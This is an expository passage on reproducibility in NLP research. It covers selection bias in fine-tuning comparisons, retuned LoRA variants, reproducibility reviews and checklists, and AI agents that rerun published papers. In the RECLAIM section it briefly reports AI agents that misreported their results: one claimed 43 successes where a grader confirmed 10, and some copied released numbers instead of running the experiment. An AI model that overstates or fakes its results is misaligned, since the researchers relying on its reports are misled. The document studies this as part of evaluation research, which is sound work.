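The 9.4-point gain for prefix tuning is too large to come only from lucky checkpoints, since luck on 138 pairs can hardly raise a score from 56 to 78. When Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints on the reporting half, the standard deviation between runs rose from 4.9 to 11.4 points. Ten runs near 56 and ten near 78 would produce about that mean and spread, which suggests that roughly half the runs learned the task in this condition and very few did in the other. Early stopping may partly explain the difference,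 because prefix tuning learns slowly and a run ends if its score stalls for ten epochs. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-trained models.

Choosing by the lowest loss instead of the highest accuracy reduced the gains to 1.2 points for adapters, 0.7 for LoRA, 0.5 for BitFit and zero for full fine-tuning. Prefix tuning still gained 8.6 points. Loss depends on the model's confidence in each answer, so it changes more smoothly between epochs than a count of correct answers.

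### Twelve tasks with separate sets

For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints on a held-out tenth of each training set and reported scores on the whole official development set. They ran 20 seeds on each of the eight smaller tasks and 10 on each of the four largest.

| | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | BitFit | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (F1) | 70.0 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 81.1 | 46.6 |
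| COPA | 54.7 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| WSC | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Average of RTE, MRPC, WiC, STS-B, BoolQ | 79.8 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Average of SST-2, QNLI, QQP, MNLI | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Average of all 12 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 74.7 |

They concluded that parameter-efficient methods other than prefix tuning do better on the smallest tasks, and that full fine-tuning does better on the largest. The result for the small tasks is much weaker than the result for the large ones, which is convincing even though the differences are only about a point.

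WSC contributes nothing to it. Four of the five methods got 66 of the 104 development examples right in every one of 20 runs, for a score of 63.46 with a standard deviation of zero. The models must have learned to give the same answer every time.

Full fine-tuning did badly on the two remaining tasks, CB and COPA. It averaged 54.7 on COPA, where guessing would score 50, and its standard deviation on CB was 13.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to overfitting, since full fine-tuning converged on COPA in fewer than 100 updates. But a baseline that barely beats guessing may have trained badly for other reasons. The sets used to choose checkpoints were also tiny, with about 25 examples for CB and 40 for COPA.

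The overall ranking depends on CB and COPA. Adapters beat full fine-tuning by 1.2 points on the 12-task average, but full fine-tuning leads by 0.4 points when these two tasks are excluded.

A second experiment better measures the advantage on small data. Chen and colleagues took seven larger tasks, cut their training sets to 500 examples, and used another 1,000 to choose checkpoints. Full fine-tuning averaged 71.5, adapters 73.1 and LoRA 72.8. The advantage over full fine-tuning was therefore one or two points, compared with six to eight on the three smallest tasks. One of the seven tasks, BoolQ, was again uninformative because full fine-tuning scored 62.17 with no spread, the result of always answering "yes". With 5,000 training examples, BitFit and full fine-tuning both scored about 82, and with 50,000 full fine-tuning led by at least 0.8 points.

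The SST-2 results probably contain an error. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning are all listed at 94.15 with a standard deviation of zero over ten runs, which would require 30 different models to each get exactly 821 of 872 examples right. Models that gave every example the same label would also have identical scores, but those scores would be about 50% because SST-2's labels are nearly balanced.

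Prefix tuning may have looked competitive in earlier papers because they reported a single run and, according to Chen and colleagues, used the same development set to choose the checkpoint and report the score. In the 20 runs, its best run came close to the best run of full fine-tuning on most of the 12 tasks, but its average was far lower.

### What extra trials add

Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem in choosing among whole runs. To simulate a researcher running *n* trials, they drew *n* of their 50 BERT-large runs at random, allowing repeats, picked the one with the best score on one half of the development set, and recorded its score on the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for each *n*.

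As the number of trials increased, the score kept rising on the half of the development set used to choose among trials, but on the half used for reporting it rose at first and then fell. The paper recommends five or ten trials, which is usually enough to avoid failed runs.

A fall is harder to explain than a plateau, because if a good score on one half barely predicts the score on the other, further trials should neither help nor hurt. The fall may be due to chance in these particular runs. With 50 draws, 64 percent of samples include the run that ranks first on the choosing half, so the simulated result depends heavily on how one or two runs happened to score on the other half. The recommendation would also hold for a plateau, because extra trials would still raise the published number without improving the model.

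### Stabilising methods on a repaired baseline

Besides selection, a baseline with poor settings or even a faulty optimizer can make a new method look better than it is. Researchers had proposed several methods to stop BERT's fine-tuning from failing and tested them with the version of Adam that lacks bias correction. Zhang and colleagues retested these methods with the correction restored.

They gave each method that needed tuning a search of similar size. They chose settings by their average score over 20 seeds on one half of the development set and reported scores on the other half. One method, pretrained weight decay, pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero.

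| Method | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 69.5 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 69.6 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 63.4 |
| MNLI start | 81.8 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 63.9 |

Pretrained weight decay no longer noticeably helped. Mixout, which Du and Nguyen also tested, scored 90.4 on MRPC, slightly below standard fine-tuning, and 89.2 on STS-B. Using a smaller learning rate for the lower layers scored 91.3 on MRPC and 89.2 on STS-B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods had mainly made up for the missing correction. Starting from a model fine-tuned on MNLI still added 12 points on RTE, but this brings in almost 400,000 extra labelled examples, which a change to the optimizer can't replace.

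The earlier experiments could have given a misleading answer even if they were carried out perfectly. Mixout probably did help people who used the faulty optimizer. A researcher who tries it today with a current library will probably see little or no improvement, but that would not show that the original scores were false.

### Retuning LoRA and its variants

The same question has come up again with LoRA, now the most common form of parameter-efficient tuning. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, the layer's output becomes

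$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where the rank *r* is the width of the narrow matrices and α is a scaling constant. If *W* has 1,024 rows and columns and *r* is 8, training changes 16,384 numbers instead of more than a million. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

Researchers have published dozens of variants that they claim beat LoRA. PiSSA starts *A* and *B* from the strongest components of *W*, and MiLoRA from the weakest. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately. Some reported gains are large, such as about 10 percent for PiSSA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

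*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 papers on such variants chose their settings. Of these, 46 reported results from a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then retuned LoRA and nine variants on language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. For each method, they tried four learning rates in each of several orders of magnitude. The table shows part of the results for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems with a batch size of 64. Each score is the mean of three runs.

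| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00036 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

PiSSA beats LoRA by three points at a learning rate of 0.0002, but LoRA wins by more than four at 0.0011. When each method uses its own best rate, the difference is 0.2 points, which is less than the spread between runs.

The other comparisons gave similar results. On Qwen3-0.6B, the peak mathematics scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. On Llama-2-13B, the largest gap among the five methods tested was 1.8 points. Each peak is the highest of many test scores, so it is probably slightly too high, but LoRA and its variants all had the same chance to benefit from this selection.

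The best learning rates differ partly because the methods start from different initial weights. In a simple model of training, the best rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature at the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B. It was about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

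Batch size can reverse a ranking too. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that PiSSA beats MiLoRA with large batches and loses to it with small ones, while plain LoRA at its best batch size beats both in mathematics. The results for Gemma-3-1B show the same reversal at a learning rate of 0.0002, where MiLoRA leads by 20.6 to 19.1 with a batch size of 16 and PiSSA leads by 19.6 to 18.4 with 128. But when each method uses its best learning rate for each batch size, the gap never exceeds 0.7 points. Most of the apparent effect of batch size comes from keeping the learning rate fixed, since larger batches need higher rates.

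These experiments used generative models and none of the GLUE tasks. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested 20 variants at a range of learning rates, both on generative models and on all the GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base. LoRA's best result was higher than most variants' best results on GLUE, mathematics and programming. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the variant LoRA-GA led LoRA by 64.1 to 52.8 at a learning rate of 0.000001. At the best rate, 0.0001, the top variant led LoRA by 75.59 to 75.51.

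LoRA does badly at low learning rates because its first gradients are small. While *B* is zero, *A* gets no gradient. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about a hundred times as large, so it learns even when the rate is too low for LoRA. This is an advantage for someone who can't tune the rate, but papers usually claim a different one, higher accuracy.

All the runs in the unified study used one fixed seed, and most methods used a rank of 8, so the results can't establish the order of variants that differ by a point. Lee and colleagues found that some differences depend on rank. For example, DoRA beat LoRA by about one point at rank 8, and PiSSA did worse than LoRA at low ranks but slightly better at high ones. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, whose designers reported a gain of about two points on Llama after a full search over learning rates. The claimed gains therefore shrink to a point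 or two in particular circumstances, and sometimes require much more memory. DoRA used 75 percent more memory than LoRA in the unified study.

### Reporting on separate data

Researchers have practical reasons for choosing and reporting on the same set. The private test sets would solve the problem, but the servers limit submissions. Chen and colleagues compared five methods with up to 20 seeds each, which would have required 100 submissions to each benchmark. At SuperGLUE's limit of six a month, that would have taken almost 17 months, so they used their own splits instead.

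Separate sets also make it harder to reuse old results. Researchers who report on the full development set can copy baselines from earlier papers, but if they hold part of it back, they have to run the baselines again. For large models and tasks, this can take more compute than testing the new method.

Several papers on parameter-efficient tuning have nevertheless used separate sets to choose checkpoints and report scores. In *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier researchers had picked the best epoch on the set they reported. They also objected to starting RTE, MRPC and STS-B from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, which others find hard to replicate. For RoBERTa, they reran the baselines from the plain pretrained weights, chose checkpoints on a validation set, and reported scores on a separate test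 set.

Liao and Monz (2024), in *3-in-1*, likewise split GLUE's development data into validation and test parts. They list the RoBERTa and LoRA papers among those that used one set for both validation and testing. Chen and colleagues, however, list LoRA among the methods whose designers kept the sets apart, so even specialists can evidently disagree about how the models in a well-known paper were chosen.

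Choosing a model on one half of the development set and reporting its score on the other half removes the selection bias but raises the standard error of the reported score by about 40 percent. Researchers can recover most of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Every example then contributes to the reported score, but none is used to score a model it helped to choose. Taking the validation data from the training set, as Chen and colleagues did, keeps the full development set for reporting but leaves fewer examples for training.

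A clean split doesn't guarantee a good baseline, though. Wu and colleagues scored 88.8 on MNLI with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, while Liu and colleagues had reported 90.2. Selection bias on a task that large is unlikely to exceed half a point, so the baseline was probably undertuned. It was also 0.9 points below the published score on QNLI and 0.7 below on QQP.

Liao and Monz copied these baseline scores into their own table. Their method, RoAd, averages 88.7 or 88.8 depending on the version, against 88.6 for full fine-tuning. They describe RoAd as the only parameter-efficient method to match or outperform full fine-tuning. With the published RoBERTa scores for MNLI, QNLI and QQP, full fine-tuning would average 88.9.

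## How often NLP results are reproduced, and what checklists have changed

When Zhou and colleagues tried to reproduce RoBERTa's scores on seven GLUE tasks, one score matched exactly, three were higher and three were lower. Across NLP as a whole, about one in seven attempts to reproduce a score also gives an exact match.

### Counting exact matches

In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) collected the published attempts to reproduce NLP results. They found 35 relevant papers by searching the ACL Anthology for titles containing "reproduc" or "replica", and 32 more elsewhere. From these they took 34 pairs of papers, each an original and a reproduction that kept the system and the evaluation as close to the original as possible. The pairs contained 549 scores that could be compared.

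| Outcome of the rerun | Scores |
|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 77 |
| Higher | 178 |
| Lower | 258 |
| No score, for example because the code didn't run | 36 |

Two often-quoted percentages from this review have different denominators. The 14.03 percent of scores that were identical to the original is 77 out of 549, which includes 36 failed attempts. Without those attempts, the total is 513, as the paper states, and the share is 15.0 percent. The 59 percent of scores that were worse than the original is a share of the 436 that changed. Worse scores make up 50 percent of all 513.

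Lower scores outnumber higher ones, 258 to 178. If each changed score were equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because many of the scores come from the same paper and tend to move together. Belz and colleagues say it is unclear why reruns under the same conditions should do worse. Either best-of-n reporting or missing settings would produce this pattern.

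The count of exact matches doesn't measure how far the other scores were from the originals. For example, Zhou and colleagues got 92.1 on QQP, which counts as a miss because RoBERTa's reported score is 92.2. In the review, about two fifths of the scores that changed were within 1 percent of the original, and about a quarter were off by more than 5 percent. Including identical scores, roughly half of all completed reruns came within 1 percent.

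The papers are not a random sample either. People tend to reproduce a paper because they want to build on it or because they doubt it, and a title search finds only reproductions announced in the title. A single study can also change the total a lot. Martijn Wieling and colleagues had a master's student rerun ten papers that had available code and data, with a limit of eight hours. Of 120 scores, 60 were identical. If all 120 are in the review's total, the other studies contributed only 17 identical scores out of 429, or 4 percent. Although half the scores in the Wieling study were identical, the student recreated identical values for just one of the ten papers, as Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) note in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*.

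A matching score also doesn't settle whether the original conclusion was right. Another team in the review recreated six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. One score was identical, the other five were within 0.036 of the originals, and the ranking was the same. The original data contained unintended clues to the answers, so the team then ran the systems on a corrected version. The scores fell sharply, so the original results, though reproducible, probably didn't measure what people had thought.

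Studies that measure success differently report different rates. In a 2019 survey that Belz and colleagues cite, researchers reported that 56.7 percent of attempts to reproduce another team's results failed to reach the same conclusions, compared with 24.9 percent of attempts to reproduce their own. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde succeeded with two of eight NLP papers (25 percent), all eight of which had open code and data.

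### Measuring the size of a gap

Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, proposes to replace the verdict "reproduced" or "not reproduced" with a number. The idea comes from metrology, the science of measurement, which treats reproducibility as the spread of repeated measurements of the same thing. The number is an adjusted coefficient of variation, which expresses the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

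$$CV^* = \left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{100\,s^*}{\bar{x}}$$

Here *n* is the number of scores, $\bar{x}$ is their mean, and $s^*$ is their standard deviation, corrected because small samples underestimate the spread. For two normally distributed scores, the correction divides the ordinary sample standard deviation by 0.798. The factor in front also corrects for small samples.

RoBERTa's reported score on RTE is 86.6 and Zhou and colleagues' reproduced score is 84.8. The mean is 85.7 and the ordinary standard deviation is 1.8/√2, or 1.273. Dividing by 0.798 gives $s^*$ = 1.595, so

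$$CV^* = 1.125 \times \frac{100 \times 1.595}{85.7} = 2.09$$

With only two scores, the formula always gives 0.997 times their difference as a percentage of their mean, so a reader can skip the corrections and calculate only the percentage. This gives 4.0 for CoLA and 0.1 for QQP.

The measure is more useful when there are many scores. Belz applied it to a program that grades language learners' essays. The original paper and four later ones reported eight scores for the same version, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732, which gives a CV* of 3.8. In one of the later papers, Yves Bestgen got 0.680 with the original code and seed on a Mac and 0.722 inside a Docker container, which packages a program with its software environment. All four reproduction papers reported similarly large gaps, but only one called its reproduction unsuccessful, a disagreement that a shared measure would at least have made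 visible.

Belz recommends first measuring the spread of scores under identical conditions, then checking how much it grows when conditions change. As a rough baseline for RTE, the scores from the ten seeds in Bui and colleagues' study have a CV* of about 1.9. The CV* of 2.09 between the reported and reproduced scores is therefore hardly more than the seed alone would explain.

But the CV* depends on where the scale starts. If we express the two RTE scores as error rates, 13.4 and 15.2 percent, the CV* rises from 2.09 to 12.5, even though the models and predictions are the same. Belz noticed the problem with human ratings of computer-written football reports, where one comparison had a CV* of 10.98 on a scale from 1 to 7 and 13.19 when the scale was shifted to start at 0. Rating scales should therefore start at 0, but this rule doesn't help with accuracy and error rate, because both already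 start there. The CV* also ignores whether a rerun scored higher or lower than the original, so it would hide the tendency of reruns to score lower. Belz gives no threshold for a good CV*, so each field has to learn what is normal.

### Students who came within 3 percent

Some reruns succeed even when beginners do them. In *NLP Reproducibility For All*, Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked 93 students in an introductory course to each reproduce one of three NLP papers by training and evaluating its systems with the original code and data. On average, their results were within 3 percent of the reported accuracy, regardless of skill level. Zhou and colleagues' RTE score would also count as a success by that 3 percent standard.

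The research team considered 24 papers and chose three, after checking that their results could be reproduced. Not all of the other 21 were failures of reproducibility, because the team also needed experiments that would run on a single GPU in a similar, fairly short time, and it rejected one paper for being too quick. It rejected others because the documentation was incomplete, the code didn't run on the university's computers, or the results differed from the published ones. The study therefore shows that beginners can repeat a well-prepared experiment, but gives little evidence of how many experiments are well prepared.

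The students took from under an hour to nearly 30 hours to get the code running, compared with two hours for the research team. The best single measure of skill explained only 18.5 percent of the variation in set-up time, and understanding the paper made no detectable difference. The most common complaint, from 38 students, was that the authors hadn't properly specified the software their code needed. When students were asked what helped, the most common answer, from 56 of them, was clear instructions.

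Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) later tested whether preparing the software in advance helps. In their experiment, reported in *From Guidelines to Practice*, they observed 47 people as each tried to run one text-analysis or machine-learning workflow from the social sciences.

| What participants received | Sessions | Completed | Errors of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public repository | 18 | 72% | 65 |
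| Improved documentation | 19 | 84% | 55 |
| Improved documentation and a ready-made software environment | 10 | 90% | 8 |

With so few sessions, the difference in completion rates could be due to chance. Errors caused by the repository fell by a statistically significant amount with the ready-made environment, but not with better instructions alone. "Completed" means the workflow ran, and nobody checked the output against a published score.

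### BERT-based metrics and the wrong column

Chen, Belouadi and Eger showed experimentally that reproducible numbers can still support a false conclusion. They tested four metrics that use BERT or related models to score machine-written text, for example by comparing a machine translation with a human one. Researchers evaluate such metrics by how closely their scores correlate with human ratings. Three of the four had reproducibility problems.

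Chen and colleagues closely reproduced the result for BERTScore, the oldest metric, with an average correlation of 0.354 against the reported 0.353. For its successor, MoverScore, they matched the reported values exactly on five of seven language pairs but got lower values for Finnish and Latvian. MoverScore's designers explained privately that they had prepared the text differently for those two languages, a difference that appeared in neither the paper nor the code.

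MoverScore's reported score was 0.743, against 0.719 for BERTScore, but that version of MoverScore used a BERT already fine-tuned on MNLI, while BERTScore used plain BERT. When both used plain BERT, they tied at 0.718. The GLUE tables that compare a model first fine-tuned on MNLI with one that was not have the same flaw.

A third metric, BaryScore, led mostly because its competitor's scores were low. The table gives average correlations with human ratings on two years of translation data, computed with BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI.

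| Metric | 2015 data | 2016 data |
|---|---|---|
| BaryScore, reported | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| BaryScore, reproduced | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| MoverScore, reported by BaryScore's designers | 0.704 | 0.657 |
| MoverScore, reproduced | 0.760 | 0.720 |

BaryScore's own results held up well, even though Chen and colleagues had to use MoverScore's fine-tuned model because BaryScore's designers hadn't released theirs. But BaryScore's lead of six or seven hundredths over MoverScore almost disappeared. BaryScore's designers hadn't stated which settings they used for MoverScore, so the cause of the low scores they reported for it is unknown.

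The original configuration of the fourth metric, SentSim, reproduced the reported scores exactly, but those scores were wrong. The evaluation script had compared SentSim's output with the wrong column of a data file instead of the human ratings, which inflated the results by 5 points. A count like that of Belz and colleagues would still classify SentSim as reproduced and BERTScore as not reproduced.

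On this evidence, talk of a reproducibility crisis is right about comparisons between methods, but less so about individual scores. BERTScore, MoverScore and BaryScore all came within 0.01 of their reported averages. The claims that each new metric beat the last did not hold up when the metrics were rerun with equal treatment, much like the claims for LoRA variants. The popular figure of 14 percent overstates the problem with scores and does not measure the problem with comparisons. It counts only scores that match to the last printed digit, although Storks and colleagues cite it as the share of experiments with "accurately reproduced results".

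### What the NLP checklist asks

Conferences have tried to prevent such problems by asking authors what they reported. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed the NLP Reproducibility Checklist in *Show Your Work*, and the main NLP conferences adopted it in 2020. It has 19 items, though not every conference used all of them.

| Part of the checklist | What the paper should include |
|---|---|
| All results | Description of the model; link to code and its software requirements; computing hardware; running time; number of parameters; validation score for each test score; explanation of the metrics |
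| Repeated experiments | Number of training and evaluation runs; range tried for each hyperparameter; best settings; number of search trials; how the best settings were chosen; summary statistics such as mean and variance |
| Datasets | Size; splits; excluded data and preprocessing; download link; how any new data was collected; languages |

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each checklist item. They must complete the checklist, but they don't have to include the information in the paper. The checklist covers many causes of the gaps on GLUE, including undisclosed searches and unexplained metrics. No item specifically covers whether fine-tuning began from an MNLI model, or whether the authors used the same examples to choose a model and report its score.

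Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Of all answers, 62.7 percent were "yes". Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except for those that answered "yes" to everything, which did worse than the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking. Careful researchers probably also do better experiments, so the trend doesn't show that good reporting gets a paper accepted.

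Reviewers at two of the conferences rated how reproducible each paper seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Code made the largest difference. Papers whose authors said they had linked to their code scored 0.30 higher than papers without it, but the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate. These ratings are only impressions, since reviewers don't normally rerun the experiments.

45.9 percent of submissions claimed to link to code, but the true share was probably lower. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, 38.8 percent of authors made this claim in 2019, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7 percent of all authors. If NLP authors overstated this at the same rate, about a third of the NLP submissions linked to code. Some authors may have meant that they would release their code later.

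This problem also weakens the evidence that the checklist improved reporting. Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with 50 papers from a 2018 conference, before the checklist existed. Eight of ten items were more common afterwards, including hyperparameters and summary statistics. But researchers had read the 2018 papers to get those figures, whereas the later figures are the authors' own claims. The answers hardly changed between the four conferences, so any improvement seems to have happened all at once, although a year is a short time to see a trend.

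### Before and after the checklists

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of self-reporting by using language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the experimental papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

Most of that increase probably had little to do with checklists. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, and the share of its papers with code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before then and 4.9 a year afterwards. The share reporting hardware details had been growing by 0.8 points a year and then grew by 11.7, which suggests that the checklist prompted authors to add a fact they already knew. Sharing code takes more work, and researchers had already begun to do it for other reasons.

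Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent, but this is a guess based on the well-established rise in sharing, since they didn't rerun any papers. They assumed that 86 percent of papers with code and data are reproducible, and 33 percent of those with data alone. Those rates come from an earlier study that tested only 7 papers of the first kind (6 were reproducible) and 15 of the second (5 were). Six out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 49 and 97 percent.

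Released code can also be incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had a language-model agent compare 100 papers with their repositories. The agent found code for 87 papers, but it could locate the code behind every result it traced for only 8 of them. It also reported 609 discrepancies, often between what the paper described and what the code did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 percent to be wrong.

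### AI agents that rerun papers

Agents can also run the experiments, which would allow far more reproductions than people have time for. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an official NeurIPS track for reproduction work, accepted 16 papers this year. The five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study published 12,026 papers in 2024.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, they chose the experiment that supports the main claim with the least computation, and set in advance the score to match, the tolerance and a computing limit. One task, for example, was to reach 79.42 percent accuracy in classifying satellite images. The agent received the paper and any materials its authors had released, but no prepared software environment. A separate language model then graded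 the run from its logs and output, because an agent's own report can't be trusted. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its runs.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent has to train the model | 33 | 27% |
| No code, so the agent has to write it | 33 | 15% |

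Across four agents and 400 attempts, the grader confirmed 73 reproductions. A language model sorted the attempts by their main outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the experiment faithfully but landed outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
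| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Couldn't install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number from the release | 9 |
| Not labelled | 28 |

One of the 73 confirmed reproductions is in the row for the wrong model or file. Computing power wasn't the obstacle, since unsuccessful attempts used on average only 29 percent of their budget.

The 76 faithful attempts that missed the score are the hardest to interpret. Nobody reran these papers by hand, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' mistakes from differences in seeds and hardware. Agents' results also vary between attempts, and each agent had only one try per paper. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents must rediscover published findings, results differed substantially between three tries at the same task.

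The success rates don't represent the best current agents, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They note that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test that uses only papers whose code is known to work. Writing the code from scratch is harder. On PaperBench, which withholds the original code, the best agent of early 2025 scored 21 percent, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On a subset of the papers, the best agent scored 27 percent and human researchers scored 41 percent.

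Two larger projects reran papers from ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. SAI, a company that reviews research, used agents to examine all 168 papers selected for talks. It completed 105 reruns, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report. SAI reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 of these reruns, and more than 80 percent in 8. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. SAI therefore reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims in 8 or 9 percent of papers, depending on which total is used.

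Missing files and outdated software caused many of these failures, and four papers relied on models that are no longer online. Other failures point to errors in the papers. One paper described a method that trains only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31 percent. Cost also limits reproduction. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one paper at about $8,900, whereas an attempt in RECLAIM, which deliberately used small experiments, cost about $12.

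The second project was an open competition in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, were to identify each paper's main claims and test them one by one. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and counted 266, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. In 23 percent, at least one claim was contradicted or disputed. Many other tests were inconclusive because files were missing or the agents ran the experiment at too small a scale.

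For 242 papers, separate teams reached conflicting results. People who reviewed the supposed refutations found that some were wrong, so an agent's failed rerun needs checking before anyone blames the paper. Other reported errors were real, including a faulty theorem and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. Several of the original authors confirmed the errors and have begun to correct their papers.

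## Reproducing the scores of prompted language models

A large generative language model can attempt BoolQ or RTE without fine-tuning. The researcher writes the question into a prompt, the model continues the text, and a program reads the answer from the continuation. The choice of program can make these scores hard to reproduce, even though there is no training run to go wrong, as there is with RoBERTa. In 2023, the same model scored 63.7 percent on a multiple-choice test with one program and 48.8 percent with another.

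### What changes without fine-tuning

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so scores don't vary with the random initial values of an output layer, the order of training examples, or failures in optimization. But the wording of the input matters much more than in fine-tuning, because a prompted model hasn't been trained on the script's input format the way a fine-tuned model has.

| Cause of a gap | With a prompted model | Reason |
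|---|---|---|
| Output-layer seed, training order, dropout | Gone | Nobody trains the model on the task |
| Optimizer, learning rate, warm-up | Gone | The same |
| Prompt wording | New | Small changes in the text can change the answer |
| Worked examples | New | The prompt may contain solved questions, whose choice and order matter |
| Answer extraction | New | A program has to find the answer in free text |
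| Sampling settings | New | They control how randomly the model picks each word |
| Model version | New | A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name |
| Metric and averaging | Persists | Papers still choose between several |
| Small evaluation sets | Persists | Some popular tests have only 30 questions |
| Hardware and rounding | Persists | They now affect the answers directly |
| Choosing settings on the reported examples | Persists | Researchers choose prompts and temperatures instead of checkpoints |
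| Extra training on related tasks | Persists | It now happens before the model's release |

Wang and colleagues designed GLUE and SuperGLUE for fine-tuning and provided no official way to prompt a model with them, so others had to invent one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe this as a general problem with older benchmarks in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They develop the Language Model Evaluation Harness, software from the non-profit research group EleutherAI that formats benchmark questions, sends them to a model and scores the answers.

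### Two ways to score one BoolQ question

Inspect Evals' *BoolQ*, a documentation page for another harness, gives an example from the dataset. The question is whether "Harry Potter and the Escape from Gringotts" is a roller coaster ride. The passage describes it as an indoor steel roller coaster in Florida, so the answer is yes.

A tutorial for the EleutherAI harness, EleutherAI's *Your First Task*, has a simple BoolQ template. The prompt consists of the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", and the two possible labels are "no" and "yes". Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the next token. (The numbers are invented.)

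| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| It | 0.42 |
| Yes | 0.30 |
| no | 0.04 |
| yes | 0.03 |
| All others | 0.21 |

Scoring by label probability compares only the two labels in the template. Lower-case "no" is slightly more likely than lower-case "yes", so the harness records "no" and marks the item wrong. The harness does not score the capitalised "Yes", which is far more likely than either label.

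Scoring by generated text lets the model write its answer. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the model might write "It is an indoor steel roller coaster, so yes." A scoring program that searches the whole sentence for "yes" or "no" will mark this right, but one that checks only the first word will find no answer and mark it wrong.

The methods can also disagree the other way round. If the two lower-case probabilities were swapped, label scoring would be right but the strict text program would still be wrong.

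Label scoring always produces an answer, but many commercial services don't provide the probabilities it needs. Text scoring is closer to what a user sees, but its scores depend on the program that extracts the answers.

*Look at the Text* (2024) compared the scores of four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when answers were judged by the probability of the first token and when they were judged by their text.

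| Model | Scored by written answer | Scored by first token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 50.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |

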